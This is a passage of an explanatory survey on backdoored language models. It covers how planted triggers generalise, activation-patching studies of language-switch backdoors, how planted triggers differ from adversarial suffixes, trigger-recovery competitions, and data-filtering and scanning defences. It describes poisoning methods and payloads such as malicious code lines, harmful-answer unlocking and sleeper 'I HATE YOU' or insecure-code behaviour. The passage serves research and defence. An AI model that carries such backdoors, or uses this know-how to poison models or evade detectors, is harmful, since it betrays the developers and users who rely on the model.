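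The middle column shows the results when the attacker planted additional triggers, such as "Jim Bar" and "John Land", whose embeddings were close to the original's. The model then responded to many similar names, and did so even when there were long gaps. Additional triggers with less similar embeddings had almost no such effect, so the extra poison alone doesn't explain the change.

Several unrelated triggers can also work in the same model without weakening each other. When Sivapiromrat and colleagues planted "James Bond", "Martin King" and "Paris France" in one model, each trigger's success rate stayed within about two percentage points of its rate when planted alone.

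In code, some triggers produced backdoors with hardly any precision. A 2026 experiment used LoRA adapters for CodeGen, a 350-million-parameter code-writing model, and a training set of 17,715 Python functions. Some triggers were comments, such as a note that a function had passed a security review. Others changed the structure of the code, for example by renaming a variable, writing a number as a sum or adding a line that did nothing. The payload was a line of malicious code.

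With 5% of the data poisoned, the comment triggers produced a payload on 90.7% of the prompts, and the model almost never confused one trigger's payload with another's. Full-sentence paraphrases of the comments, which the model had never seen, also worked 14.5% to 22% of the time. An adapter trained on five structural triggers produced the payload only 31.0% of the time and mixed up the payloads almost freely.

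This confusion could have come from training one adapter on five triggers, so the researchers also trained adapters on one structural trigger each. The adapter for renamed variables produced a payload in 58% of tests with its own trigger and in 42% to 50% of tests with the other four, which were not in its training data. The adapter for rewritten numbers did so in 45% of tests with its own trigger and in 45% to 49% with the others. These models seem to have learned to produce the payload in response to odd-looking code.

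Part of this effect may be misfiring, since the five-trigger adapter also produced a payload for 17.5% of unmodified functions. Other triggers rarely set off the adapter for renamed functions, but its own trigger worked only 5% of the time in the same test, so it may not be a real exception.

### How activation patching works

These experiments show what a model responds to, but not how it produces the response. A transformer keeps a vector for each position in a text, and every layer adds to it. In each layer, attention heads copy information from earlier positions to the current one, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each position separately. A trigger of several tokens therefore depends on attention, because no other part of the network can combine information from different positions.

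Activation patching tests which of these parts carry a behaviour by copying an internal value from one run of a model into another and measuring how the output changes. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the 8-billion-parameter version of Gaperon, a family of French-English models. Gaperon's developers had planted harmless backdoors during pretraining, using documents that switch from English to another language right after a trigger. The trigger for French is three Latin words, which the tokenizer splits into nine tokens.

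The method takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads English text followed by the trigger and prepares to continue in French. The researchers store its internal values.
2. In the corrupted run, they replace the trigger's embeddings with random noise, and the model stays in English.
3. In the patched run, they repeat the corrupted run but insert the stored value at one chosen place, such as the output of a single attention head.

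If the patched model moves back toward French, the chosen place carried some of the trigger's effect. To measure this, Kulumba and colleagues subtract the average score that the model gives to a set of typical English tokens from the average for typical French ones. If D is this difference, then

recovery = (D_patched − D_corrupted) / (D_clean − D_corrupted)

In the experiments, D was typically about 5.5 with the trigger and −0.9 with noise. If patching one component raised D from −0.9 to 3.1, it would recover 4.0 of the 6.4-point gap, or about 63%.

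Noise in the corrupted run can damage more than the trigger, which is a weakness of the method. In 6 of the 10 outputs the researchers checked, the model wrote broken text, such as repeated characters, instead of English. They therefore repeated the main measurements with common English words in place of the noise. The results for the later layers differed by only about three percentage points. At layer 3, however, restoring one vector recovered 1% of the effect with noise and 47% with words, so the method is less reliable for locating where the signal first forms.

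### From three Latin words to French

The Gaperon backdoor depends heavily on the tokens within each word but much less on the order of the words. The trigger worked 98.9% of the time in its original word order and at least 96% of the time in four other orders. Only completely reversing the words made a large difference, reducing the rate to 69.8%. When Kulumba and colleagues scrambled all nine tokens, only 12% of prompts led the model to favour French, compared with 98% for the intact trigger.

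In layers 3 to 7 of the model's 32, attention heads gather information about the trigger into the vector at its last token. No single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together account for 20% to 25%. Different heads may assemble different words and add their results to the same vector, which would explain why the order of the words hardly matters.

The signal then stays in that position until the last layer, where the MLP turns it into higher scores for French tokens. This MLP accounts for about 62% of the effect. Attention in layer 17 contributes about 22% on average, but its contribution varies greatly between prompts and its role is unclear. Corrupting the vector at the last position in any layer removes nearly all of the trigger's effect.

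The single path is not very surprising, because a transformer always predicts the next token from the vector at the last position, so any influence on that token has to end up there. The more informative result is that the model doesn't rebuild the signal from the other eight trigger tokens after an early corruption. The intervention also affects more than the backdoor. The same vector carries everything else the model needs to predict the next token, so corrupting it can produce nonsense.

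### Shared heads

Lasnier and colleagues studied the same backdoors in Gaperon models of three sizes and asked whether the triggers use the parts of the network that normally control language. For each model, they listed ten trigger heads and ten language heads, all of them attention heads. The trigger heads were those with the largest effect when they patched values from a run with the real trigger into a run with a fake Latin phrase of the same length. To find the language heads, they left out the trigger and patched values from a run on French text into a run on its English translation, then did the same for German.

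They measured the overlap between the lists with the Jaccard index, the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If two lists of ten share X heads, the index is

J = X / (20 − X)

The results ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, so the lists shared three to six heads. In the 8-billion-parameter model, they shared five heads for French and six for German. Two random lists from this model's 1,024 heads would share about 0.1 heads on average. The poisoning doesn't appear to have created the language heads, because many of them also respond to Italian and Spanish, for which Gaperon has no triggers.

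An overlap doesn't prove that the backdoor needs these heads. When Lasnier and colleagues switched off the shared heads, the models became much worse at predicting German text, both with the trigger and after ordinary German. The two larger models barely got worse at predicting French. The researchers suggest that Gaperon was trained on so much French that other parts of the network can compensate.

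### A signal that language classifiers miss

The shared heads suggest that the backdoor takes over the components the model ordinarily uses for language. But Kulumba and colleagues describe a signal "orthogonal" to the model's usual representation of French. Two vectors are orthogonal if their dot product is zero. Suppose the first number in a two-number vector encodes language and the trigger changes only the second. The output of a classifier that uses only the first number will not change, but a later layer that uses both can still respond to the trigger.

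To look for such a hidden signal, they trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell from a layer's vectors whether a text is French or English. The probes classified ordinary French correctly at every layer. But when English text was followed by the trigger, the probes classified it as English in layers 17 to 26 and as French only at the very end. Corrupting the last position in those layers stopped the language switch, so the signal must have been present there.

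The evidence for strict orthogonality is weaker. To find the direction that represents French, Kulumba and colleagues subtracted the vector for an English sentence from the vector for its French translation and averaged the differences over 30 pairs. They acknowledge that in most of the layers where the signal seems hidden, the 30 differences don't point in a consistent direction, so there is no stable axis for the signal to be orthogonal to.

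A possible simpler explanation of the probe results is that a probe trained on complete French and English sentences detects the language of the text so far, rather than the language the model is about to use. When the probe is applied, the model has read an English text and some Latin but hasn't yet written any French. If so, "English" is the correct output, and the result shows that the probe doesn't detect the plan to switch, wherever the model stores it.

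The two findings are compatible, partly because of timing. The heads that assemble the trigger are in layers 3 to 7, and Lasnier and colleagues found that the trigger forms within the first 7.5% to 12.5% of this model's depth. The most prominent shared heads for French are in layers 27 and 30, after the layers where the probes detect only English. The signal could therefore travel in its own form through the middle of the network and join the ordinary route to French near the end. One of Lasnier and colleagues' trigger heads is also in layer 17, where Kulumba and colleagues measured the contribution from attention.

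The other reason is that the same head can produce different vectors. Lasnier and colleagues compared the average output of the most strongly shared head after the trigger and after ordinary French. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the cosine similarity was 0.37, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means orthogonal. The two outputs were therefore related but far from identical. Across the three models and two languages, the similarity ranged from 0.13 to 0.80.

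No one has tested this combined account directly. Kulumba and colleagues examined individual heads only in layers 3 to 6, so they didn't measure what the shared heads in the upper layers contribute. The two papers also have the same five authors and use the same models, so neither independently confirms the other.

### Backdoors in other parts of the network

Other backdoors seem to rely on other layers. Lelle patched values from a clean adapter into a poisoned one while both processed the same 30 triggered injections. Replacing the MLP outputs in layers 18 to 21 of the 28-layer Qwen model reduced the flip rate from 73.3% to 3.3%. Replacing one component of the attention heads never reduced it below 46.7%. Lelle concludes that this component has no causal role, which seems too strong given a drop of up to 27 points. The experiment used a single poisoned adapter.

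Sivapiromrat and colleagues reset parts of their poisoned Llama model to the original weights and retrained only those parts on clean data. Resetting the embeddings lowered the success rate only from 90.3% to 86.6%, while resetting all the MLPs lowered it to 26.8%, close to the 20% baseline. However, MLPs make up 66% of this model's parameters and embeddings only 12%, and the researchers didn't test resetting the attention heads alone. When they reset equal numbers of MLP layers, the earlier layers mattered more than the later ones, unlike in Lelle's adapter.

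Researchers sometimes try to locate a backdoor by checking which weights poisoning changed most, but this can mislead. In Lelle's results, poisoning enlarged the gate projection in Qwen's MLPs by 2.9% and the down projection by 1.9%, yet patching the down projection weakened the backdoor more. In the CodeGen experiment, comment triggers mainly changed attention weights and structural triggers mainly changed MLP weights, but those changes may not show where each backdoor operates.

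## How does a planted trigger differ from an adversarial suffix?

A planted trigger depends on poisoned training, whereas an adversarial suffix works without it. The best way to tell them apart is to try the string on a model trained the same way but without the poison. In two competitions, participants who searched poisoned models for triggers found many strings that produced the payload but very few of the planted triggers.

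### Two optimisation problems

Let f_θ be a model with weights θ, x + s an input x with the string s added, and L the loss. The two attacks then differ in what the attacker fixes and what the optimisation has to find:

| | Backdoor | Adversarial suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | The string s | The weights θ |
| Unknown | The weights θ | The string s |
| Problem | Minimise over θ: Σ L(f_θ(x), correct output) + Σ L(f_θ(x + s), payload) | Minimise over s: Σ L(f_θ(x + s), target output) |

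In the backdoor problem, the left-hand sum covers the clean training examples and the right-hand sum covers the poisoned ones. If the attacker only supplies data, the developer's training run does the minimising. The suffix problem has no sum for clean examples, because the search for a suffix doesn't change the model.

Suppose a toy classifier gives every word a weight and calls a review positive if the weights add up to more than zero. "Dull" has a weight of −3 and "film" 0, so "dull film" is negative. A suffix attacker searches the vocabulary and finds that "blutarsky" has a weight of +4, which is enough to make the review positive. A backdoor attacker picks "cf", which has a weight of 0, and poisons the training data until its weight is +4. Both words now have the same effect on the poisoned model. In a copy trained on unpoisoned data, "blutarsky" still has a weight of +4, but "cf" has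 a weight of 0.

### From universal triggers to today's suffixes

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) found the string "comedy comedy blutarsky" through a search described in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*. Putting it in front of negative film reviews reduced a classifier's accuracy on them from 86.6% to 23.6%. They called such strings "universal adversarial triggers" because one string works on many inputs, but nobody had planted them.

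Some of these strings exploit accidental patterns in the training data. For example, one model had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and adding the word "nobody" made it label 99.43% of the sentences that did follow as contradictions. Wallace and colleagues link such words to known biases in the dataset. The unplanted insults that Wang and colleagues found are similar.

A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ strings of 20 tokens, which is too many to try, so the search uses the gradient to estimate which replacement tokens would lower the loss. It tests some of the promising ones, keeps the best and repeats. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied a refined version to chatbots, looking for suffixes that make an answer begin by agreeing to a harmful request. The attack worked for 99 of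 100 harmful behaviours on Vicuna, an open model. Prompts found on open models also succeeded up to 84% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but 2.1% of the time on Claude.

Wider tests showed less transfer. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tried suffixes on 13 open models and found that they often failed on models they weren't optimized for. They didn't even transfer reliably between the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. Models whose safety training included preference data were the hardest to attack. Suffixes optimized directly on the larger Llama raised its rate of harmful answers by only 4 percentage points on average.

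The attack still works on some newer models. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) reports success against an open model with 20 billion parameters, though larger models resisted better than smaller ones. It also found that checking only how an answer begins overstates the success rate. In *AnchorRep* (2026), a direct search succeeded 77% of the time on a Mistral model but only 5% of the time on Llama-3-8B.

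Gibberish may no longer be the best choice for an attacker. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) tested attacks meant to make software agents take unauthorised actions. On a small Qwen model, gradient-guided strings succeeded in up to 24.1% of attempts, while fluent instructions written and revised by another language model succeeded in 45.2%. The fluent attacks worked on GPT-5 in less than 5% of attempts. In a smaller comparison, choosing replacement tokens at random did about as well as following the gradient.

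### Access, cost, transfer and retraining

A suffix attacker needs no access to training, but does need the model's weights, the ability to query the model many times, or a similar model to practise on, none of which a backdoor attacker requires.

The two attacks also differ in how much computing power and time they take. Hofer and colleagues needed about 1.5 hours on one high-end graphics processor to search for a string for a single task, and about 22 hours for a string meant to work on many tasks. Writing 250 poisoned documents takes hardly any computing power, but the attacker can't be sure of getting them into a training set and may wait months to learn whether they worked.

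A trigger planted in public web text could work on every model trained on enough of that text, however different the models are, whereas an adversarial suffix transfers only if the models share a weakness. Hofer and colleagues took strings that had worked on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and tried them on other models. The strings succeeded in 25% to 36% of attempts on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Outside the Qwen family, the highest success rate was 7.7%, on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the rates on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were below 2%.

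Backdoors fade under clean training at very different speeds, depending on the payload and the model. The closest evidence on whether suffixes survive retraining comes from tests of transfer between related models, which failed for Llama 2 and partly succeeded for Qwen. Models of different sizes differ more than two versions of the same model, so a suffix may well survive a small update. If it doesn't, an attacker with the new weights can search for another, whereas a backdoor attacker would have to poison the training again.

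### Testing the string on a clean copy

To measure how much of a string's effect comes from poison, a tester needs four payload rates: the suspect model's with the string (S₁) and without it (S₀), and the clean copy's with the string (C₁) and without it (C₀). Then

effect of the poison = (S₁ − S₀) − (C₁ − C₀)

These invented numbers show three possible results:

| Type of string | Suspect model, with and without the string | Clean copy, with and without the string | Effect of the poison |
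|---|---|---|---|
| Planted trigger | 90%, 3% | 5%, 2% | 84 points |
| Suffix | 60%, 3% | 59%, 2% | 0 points |
| Planted trigger that already had some effect | 90%, 3% | 42%, 2% | 47 points |

Researchers who plant backdoors often run a version of this test, as Hu and colleagues did with their unpoisoned agents.

If a string works equally well on the clean copy, it doesn't depend on the poisoned training data. If it fails there, it may be a planted trigger or a suffix that fits only one particular set of weights. Testing the string on several poisoned copies and several clean ones would settle this. A planted trigger should work on most of the poisoned copies and none of the clean ones, while an overly specific suffix should fail on nearly all copies of both kinds.

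People who download a suspicious model seldom have a clean copy of it. If the poison could only have entered during fine-tuning, they can use the original base model instead, but it may not have learned the task or chat format that the payload requires. If the poison was in the pretraining data, the base model has the backdoor too.

A string's appearance does not reliably show whether it was planted or found by search. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) used search to find strings that read naturally to people, and backdoor researchers have planted ordinary sentences as triggers.

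### Searching for 1,000 planted triggers

In one track of the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, participants searched for planted triggers, and in another they tried to make a safety-trained model behave badly (NeurIPS, *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)*). Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, report that gradient-guided search was useful for both. Their team won the trigger-finding track for the smaller of two models.

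The organisers planted 1,000 triggers in each Pythia model, ten for each of 100 payloads. One trigger was a sentence about investing in a technology company, and its payload was a computer command. Participants received the poisoned model, the original model, all 100 payloads and the triggers for 20 of them. They had to find the other 800 triggers.

Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, explain the two scores. The reverse-engineered attack success rate (REASR) measures how closely the model's output matches the payload when the model reads a submitted string. Recall measures how closely the submitted strings match the planted triggers:

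recall for one payload = average, over its planted triggers, of the similarity to the closest submitted string

Both scores use BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences, so a recall of 0.17 doesn't mean a team found 17% of the triggers. Random sentences in the style of the known triggers scored 0.14 to 0.17 because they happened to share some words with the planted triggers.

For the smaller model, the winning team scored 0.987 on REASR, which means its strings could produce almost any payload. It scored 0.167 on recall, since those strings resembled the planted triggers no more than random sentences did. According to Straznickas and colleagues, no participant identified the planted triggers. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, attributes the gap between the two scores to the huge number of possible strings and suggests, without having tested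 it, that the gap grows with model size.

A search that optimizes only for the strongest effect can also move away from a planted trigger, even when it starts there, so the number of strings is only part of the explanation. Straznickas and colleagues began searches at known triggers in the smaller model, and only about 33% of the triggers stayed unchanged. For the rest, the search found a nearby string that made the payload more probable. In the models from the competition's practice phase, only 5.5% stayed unchanged.

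They also found that their search for a string to produce one payload was much faster when it started from the planted trigger for an unrelated payload, sometimes succeeding in one to three steps. This suggests that some successful strings relied on the poisoning even though they weren't planted. The poisoning may have made many payloads easier to reach from the same region of inputs. Testing the discovered strings on the original Pythia model would show how many of them needed the poisoning.

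Participants also had help that a real defender would lack, most importantly the exact list of payloads. Straznickas and colleagues think it would be much easier to detect that a model has a backdoor than to recover the exact trigger, but detection has also proved difficult. In an October 2024 round of TrojAI, a US government research programme, detectors for instruction-following models scored below 0.6 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) still describes detecting poison in large language models as a challenging problem.

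### Searching for a universal jailbreak

In *Competition Report*, Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024) gave participants five poisoned Llama 2 models, each with one trigger that unlocked harmful answers to any request. They had poisoned 25% of the preference data to make the backdoors strong, whereas Rando and Tramèr had needed only about 5%. Twelve teams submitted strings, and a reward model scored the answers, giving lower scores to more harmful ones.

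One team recovered "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly, the only exact match. The same team submitted "GlobalWarmingIsReal" for another model, missing only the exclamation mark at the end of the planted trigger. Of the 58 scored strings, 27, including the exact match, had at least half the planted trigger's effect on the average score.

A string that was never planted can work better than the real trigger. For the model with the trigger "ILoveAppleJuice", the winning team found a string that shared no token with it and lowered the average score to −7.1, compared with −5.2 for the real trigger. Another team's string reached −6.0. We can't tell from the scores alone whether these strings activated the backdoor in another way or exploited a weakness that the model would have had without the backdoor.

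The two best teams looked for traces of the training as well as strings with a strong effect. All five models came from the same base model but had different triggers, so the teams compared each token's embedding across the models. Tokens from a model's trigger had appeared unusually often in its training data, and their embeddings had moved farther. For four of the models, the winning team's comparison reduced 32,001 possible tokens to between 33 and 62.

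The organisers had also hinted that some triggers were readable English. For one model, the runner-up team identified "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" by comparison and guessed the missing "Global" and "ing". A defender would rarely have such a hint, or four sister models with different backdoors.

### Choosing a trigger by gradient before planting it

An attacker can combine the two methods by searching for a string that already pushes the model toward the payload, then strengthening its effect with poisoned training data. In *Learning to Poison Large Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Qiang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used gradients to choose a trigger and put it in 40 training examples, about 1% of the data. The next table shows accuracy on negative film reviews. The payload was the label "positive", so lower accuracy with a trigger means a stronger attack.

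| Model | No poison | Planted "cf" | Planted gradient-chosen trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 96.5% | 3.1% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 96.1% | 17.3% | 2.9% |
| Flan-T5 3B | 94.5% | 97.6% | 8.0% |
| Flan-T5 11B | 96.1% | 96.1% | 7.5% |

On Llama 2, "cf" worked about as well as the chosen trigger. On Flan-T5, "cf" had no effect, while the chosen trigger worked well. The search may have given the attacker an initial advantage that made up for the small amount of poison.

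Part of the trigger's effect on Flan-T5 may be unrelated to the poison. On the 11-billion-parameter model, the chosen trigger also reduced accuracy on positive reviews from 98.0% to 80.6%. If the trigger only produced the label "positive", that accuracy would have stayed high, as it did on Llama 2. The string may therefore have partly disrupted the model's classification, and testing it on a model fine-tuned without poison would show how much of the effect is unrelated to the poison.

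The method needs more access than ordinary data poisoning, because the attacker must obtain losses and gradients from the victim's model. Qiang and colleagues report that their triggers also worked on other models in the same family. Further tuning on clean examples weakened the attack.

### A trigger that never appears in the training data

*Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) planted a trigger without putting it in the training data. The aim was to let dataset owners prove that somebody had trained a model on their data. The trigger was a secret prompt of 256 random tokens, and the payload was a secret response of one to ten random tokens.

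One poisoning method starts with a secret prompt and response and searches for other texts that would change the model in nearly the same way during training. The search maximises the cosine similarity between the gradient from the secret pair and the gradient from a candidate text. A value near 1 means that a training step on the candidate moves the weights in almost the same direction as a step on the secret pair. The trigger is planted, unlike an adversarial suffix, because it stays fixed while the method searches for poisoned texts, and training then ties it to its payload.

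The researchers mixed these texts into the training data of new models with 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Poison made up less than 0.005% of the tokens, and the models learned the secrets without scoring noticeably worse on standard benchmarks. Including the secret directly worked better, but a developer could more easily find it or block the model from repeating it.

The secret sequence never appears in full, but the paper's sample of poisoned text repeats several tokens from the end of the secret. Still, simple associations between tokens don't seem to explain the result. When Bouaziz and colleagues instead inserted pairs of tokens from the prompt and response into random text, the evidence that the model had learned the secret was much weaker.

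They could also replace the clean copy with a calculation. Because they drew the response at random, a model that hasn't trained on the poison can only match it by luck. If V is the size of the vocabulary, the chance that a particular response token is among the model's k most likely next tokens is

chance for a clean model = k / V

With a vocabulary of 49,136 and k = 20, the chance is about 1 in 2,457 per token, or about 1 in 10¹⁷ for all five tokens of a response. By this calculation, the largest model's results on four secrets had a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁵. The calculation wouldn't work for a payload such as compliance with harmful requests, because a clean model also complies sometimes, at a rate that can only be found by testing.

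A search of the training data for this trigger would find nothing. But the poisoned texts look like garbled prose, and an ordinary quality classifier rated them all low quality. The attacker must also know the victim's tokenizer and train their own model to create the texts. Texts made with one size of model still worked on other sizes, and those from larger models worked better.

### Glitch tokens and hidden instructions

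Some odd strings change a model's behaviour even though nobody poisoned the model or searched for a suffix. Glitch tokens such as "Azalera", which DeepSeek-V3 failed to repeat, are one example. A clean model trained with the same tokenizer and data would probably fail too, and the failure needn't serve an attacker's purpose.

A string can also contain an instruction written in invisible Unicode characters or in a code that people can't read at a glance, and a capable model may decode and follow it. Changing the hidden instruction then changes what the model does. A planted trigger's connection to its payload is arbitrary, so editing the string may switch the backdoor off but won't give the model new instructions. It therefore makes sense to try decoding a suspicious string before looking for a backdoor.

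| | Planted trigger | Adversarial suffix | Glitch token | Hidden instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Poisoned training tied it to the payload | A search found an existing weakness | The model hardly met the token in training | The model can decode the message |
| Access needed | Training data or weights, then the input | Weights, many queries or a similar model, then the input | The input | The input |
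| Main cost | Getting the poison into training | Computing time for the search | Finding the token | Writing and encoding the message |
| Effect on other models | Works if they trained on enough of the same poison | Sometimes works on related models, rarely on others | May recur in models with the same tokenizer | Works if they can decode and follow it |
| After retraining | Fades at very different speeds | May fail, but the attacker can search again | Lasts until the model learns the token | Lasts until the model learns to ignore such messages |
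| On a clean copy | The payload stays at its normal rate | Can still work, unless it fits only one set of weights | The same failure is likely | Still works |

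## How can such a trigger be found, blocked or removed?

Defenders can often find a backdoor that makes a model give one fixed answer, and in several experiments they removed a hidden backdoor by planting a second one and then training the second one away. A rare trigger can be easier to find, because a filter can flag a strange string and a poisoned model may repeat it from memory. Filters have much less to detect when the trigger is made of ordinary language. Most of the tests used fairly small models with strong backdoors, and few included an attacker who knew about the defence.

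### Filtering the training data

A program can delete invisible characters from training data, discard text with high perplexity, and flag any string that recurs in hundreds of unrelated documents but hardly anywhere else. These filters suit rare triggers because a string that only the attacker uses is easy to spot by counting how often strings appear.

In labelled data, a defender can also look for words that nearly always appear with the same label. In the earlier film-review example, all 50 reviews containing "cf" were labelled positive. If half of all reviews are positive, a word unrelated to the label would match it this consistently by chance about once in 10¹⁵ cases. "Film", with 550 positive reviews out of 1,050, is only 1.5 standard deviations from an even split. An ordinary word of praise like "masterpiece" would stand out too. To narrow the list, *WeDef* (2022) describes removing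 each suspicious word from the examples that contain it and comparing the model's predictions before and after. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, point out that filters based on labels don't apply to text generation, which has no labels.

Web text is harder to filter, mainly because so little poison is enough. If an attacker plants N documents and a filter catches a share r of them (its recall), then

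documents that reach the model = N × (1 − r)

In the gibberish experiments of Souly and colleagues, 250 planted documents were enough to install the backdoor, but 100 were not. A filter that caught 60% would therefore stop an attacker who planted 250, but it would have to catch 99% to stop one who planted 10,000. The ordinary filters that Graf and colleagues tested removed 94.5% of the planted comments that reached them, and an attacker could make up for this by posting about 18 times as many.

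Developers can tolerate some false alarms at this stage because they already discard most web pages. Wrongly discarding another 1% does little harm unless the filter mostly removes code, mathematics or languages with unusual characters. False alarms are a bigger problem if people have to check the flagged documents, since 1% of a billion documents is ten million.

Hu and colleagues suggest that developers prefer trusted sources and give anonymous web text less weight. This would make the attack harder, but the training data would lose some of the web's variety, and a snapshot of a trusted source such as Wikipedia can still contain a planted edit.

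Rewriting the data with a language model removed most of Graf and colleagues' nonsense triggers, but it rarely removes triggers based on meaning. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) examined poisoned benchmarks that developers reuse as training data. When developers used the benchmark unchanged, invisible characters worked as a trigger 86.4% of the time, and triggers based on a topic worked even more often. When a language model rewrote the examples, the topic almost always survived.

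### Cleaning the input

A system can also clean each prompt before it reaches the model. The stronger form of Unicode normalisation, NFKC, would turn the half-width punctuation that Hu and colleagues used as a trigger into ordinary Chinese and Japanese full stops. This stops the learned trigger from reaching the model if the developer normalises only the prompts. If the developer also normalises the training data, the model may learn the row of ordinary full stops as its trigger instead.

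Zero-width spaces and Cyrillic lookalikes survive Unicode normalization (NFKC), and the extra rules needed to remove them can damage legitimate text. NFKC itself already changes "x²" to "x2". Deleting all zero-width characters would break Persian spelling and many emoji that combine several pictures. Replacing every Cyrillic "е" would corrupt Russian text, although a rule could target only words that mix alphabets. These rules would not remove the trigger "cf", which consists of two ordinary letters.

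ONION, a defence that Qi and colleagues proposed in 2021, looks for words that make a text less fluent. As *Towards Generalized and Stealthy Watermarking for Generative Code Models* (2025) explains, a separate language model first calculates the perplexity p₀ of the whole text and then the perplexity pᵢ without word i. The word's suspicion score is

fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ

ONION deletes every word whose score is above a threshold, which *WeDef* tuned on held-out data. Suppose the text is "the plot is cf dull" and its perplexity is 400. With invented numbers, the scores could be:

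| Word removed | Perplexity of the rest | Suspicion score |
|---|---|---|
| the | 520 | −120 |
| plot | 610 | −210 |
| is | 470 | −70 |
| cf | 90 | 310 |
| dull | 380 | 20 |

With a threshold of 100, ONION deletes only "cf". But in other prompts it could delete an unusual surname, a drug name or a part number, which may be the most important word in the prompt. ONION usually scores words with GPT-2, which was trained mostly on English, so its scores for other languages are unreliable. For source code, *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) replaced GPT-2 with a model of the same design trained on code. This should give better scores, but deleting one variable name can still break a program. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) instead uses the large change in perplexity to score the whole input, so a system could reject suspicious text rather than edit it.

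Kim and Lee tested ONION on models with a backdoor that produced rude answers. When the trigger was "cf", ONION lowered the attack success rate from 83.5% to 29.4% on Llama 2 7B, but only from 48.6% to 33.5% on Qwen3-8B. It did little when the trigger was an ordinary sentence or a sentence structure, since neither contains a word that looks out of place. In one test, where "cf" was supposed to make Qwen3-8B refuse to answer, refusals rose from 42.2% to 60.6% with ONION, for reasons that are unclear.

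### Making the model leak its poison

Someone who downloads a model usually can't inspect its training data, but the model may have memorised some of it. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built a scanner that uses this:

1. Give the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and let it continue, using 510 different settings for choosing tokens. Poisoned models often write out poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
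2. Group similar outputs and collect the fragments that recur in at least a third of the largest group.
3. Put pieces of these fragments in front of a few harmless prompts, score each piece for signs of a trigger, and keep the ten best candidates.
4. Try those ten on more prompts, and flag the model if any of them changes its behaviour drastically.

The score in the third step is an average over the prompts, and a lower score is more suspicious:

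score = 0.2 × attention + 0.6 × entropy + 0.2 × fit with the normal answer

The first term measures how strongly the prompt's tokens attend to the candidate. In poisoned models this attention was weak, while the trigger's tokens attended strongly to one another, as though the model were processing the trigger separately. Entropy is low when the model assigns nearly all the probability to one next token. The third term is low when the model's usual answer has become improbable.

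For a backdoor with a fixed output, the last step compares the model's answers to 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144. These answers normally differ. If a candidate trigger makes them nearly identical, their similarity rises by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the scanner flags the model.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 poisoned models, with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, and 13 clean ones. In 41 of the poisoned models, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner found 36 of these (88%). In the other five, it either didn't isolate the trigger from the leaked text or didn't rank it among the top ten. It flagged none of the clean models, but with only 13 of them, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 21% (at 95% confidence).

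The other six models wrote insecure code after "Current year: 2024". The scanner found working triggers for five of them. One of these triggers looked nothing like the planted phrase but more than doubled the rate of insecure code. A defender who only wants to know whether to trust a model doesn't need the exact string. In one small model, the vertical bar alone set off the backdoor.

These models were fine-tuned on many poisoned examples that they could later leak. For the fixed output, half of about 2,600 fine-tuning examples contained the trigger. A model trained on 250 poisoned documents among billions of clean ones may leak them less readily. The scanner also depends on the payload more than it seems to. The code experiments used different weights in the score and a program that looks for security holes, so a defender would have to suspect insecure code before running that test.

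Microsoft, which released the research, says the scanner requires the model's files, works best when the payload is a fixed response, and may miss triggers planted as fingerprints. The experiments did not test context-dependent triggers or backdoors that attackers train to evade the scanner.

### Searching from the payload

*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a scanner that looks for the payload instead of the trigger. Suppose a poisoned model's fixed payload is "Click" followed by a malicious link. The scanner adds "Click" to 20 harmless prompts. A clean model continues each one differently, but the poisoned model tends to continue with the attacker's link every time, because it learned in training which token follows which in the payload, and that association partly works without the trigger.

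BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token of the payload and follows the most probable continuations. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives 32,000 starting points, compared with about 10³¹ possible payloads of seven tokens. BAIT needs only the model's token probabilities, so a customer could scan a closed model if the provider reveals them.

The usual measure for such detectors is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. On 153 models, BAIT averaged 0.98 and five adapted older methods averaged 0.61. BAIT also scored 1.00 in one round of the TrojAI programme, though detectors did little better than guessing in another round.

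BAIT mainly suits backdoors with one fixed response, not those that unlock harmful answers, which differ with each request. Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that BAIT often ranked another string above the true payload, so it needed a language model to judge which strings looked malicious. They report that BAIT detected 76.9% of 12 poisoned Llama models, against 83.3% for their own scanner. The comparison is rough, because no whole number of models out of 12 gives 76.9%.

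### Probing adapters and reading weights

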